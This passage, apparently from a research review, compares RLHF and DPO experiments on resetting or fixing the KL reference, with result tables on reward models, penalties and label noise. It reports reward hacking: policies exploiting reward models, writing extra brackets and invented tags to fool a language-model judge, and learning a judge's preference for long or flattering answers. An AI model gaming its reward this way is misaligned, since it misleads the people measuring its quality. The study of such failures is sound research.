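| Experiment | Reward | Training between reference updates | Effect of a moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Reward model trained on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons and refreshed each round | 6,000 PPO steps | Worse, but the starting checkpoint moved too |
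| Reddit summaries, GRPO | Frozen reward model, about 278,000 comparisons | 200 steps | Better for three models, level for one |
| AlpacaFarm, GRPO | Frozen reward model, 43,000 or 86,000 comparisons | 200 steps | Slightly better for one model, worse for two |
| Xiong and colleagues | Program checks the answer | One round of DPO on new pairs | Better |
| Reddit summaries, TR-DPO | Preference pairs, no separate reward model | Regular intervals | No consistent effect |
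| Fu and Xue | New pairs each round, some labels swapped | One round of DPO | No fixed reference tested; a merged one beat the latest policy |

The difference between learned and verifiable rewards explains part of the pattern. A further experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* isolates it well. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K twice, checking correctness with a rule in one case and with a small language model in the other:

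| Policy and source of the reward | No penalty | KL penalty towards a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 0.5B, language model | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 1.5B, language model | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and hardly affected the larger one's. With the language model as judge, the penalty raised both models' accuracy, because without it the policies learned to earn high scores by writing extra brackets and invented tags. The researchers didn't tune the penalty here, so these effect sizes are only rough. The result fits Xiong and colleagues' success with checked answers, but it can't explain why resets also worked with a learned reward on Reddit summaries.

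Reward quality fits more of the evidence. Resets did best with the reward model trained on the most comparisons, and on AlpacaFarm they clearly beat the fixed reference only in the run that apparently had the strongest reward model. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were the smallest and had the least data, and continuing from the last policy performed very badly in their experiments. We would also expect this pattern from the accumulation formula. The evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks, model sizes and judges also varied.

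The number of steps per round seems to matter mainly in combination with the penalty. Longer intervals between resets helped on Reddit summaries, where the runs with resets used β between 0.2 and 0.4. A penalty that strong lets the policy settle near the reference. Wolf and colleagues trained for 30 times as many steps with a coefficient thousands of times smaller, so their policies kept moving until they exploited the reward model. The advice to let each round settle before a reset therefore applies only when the penalty is strong enough to stop the policy from moving further.

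Label noise is the least well-tested explanation. Fu and Xue found that swapped labels can turn steady improvement into a late decline, and Xiong and colleagues got their gains with nearly error-free labels. But without a fixed-reference run trained on the same noisy labels, we can't tell how much of the decline the moving reference caused.

### What simulated judges leave out

In most of these studies, the same model supplies the training labels and grades the final policy, so learning any of that model's flaws improves the measured results. If it prefers long answers, a policy that learns to write longer ones appears to improve, and a reward model that learns the same preference appears accurate. Fu and Xue partly avoided this problem by using a different model to compute their win rates.

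The mismatch that a gold reward model is supposed to measure can also affect the gold model itself. It was also trained on comparisons of ordinary responses, and a policy that has moved 200 nats may write text unlike any of those responses. Wolf and colleagues' gold scores at those distances show that the two reward models score the text differently, but people might have noticed the decline earlier or later.

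Simulated labels also lack some features of human error that matter when testing a moving reference. Fu and Xue's swaps were equally likely for every pair and independent from round to round. People make more mistakes on close pairs, and they may share a bias, such as a preference for confident or flattering answers, that lasts through every round. Errors from a shared bias don't cancel, so an experiment with random swaps probably understates the risk of moving the reference.
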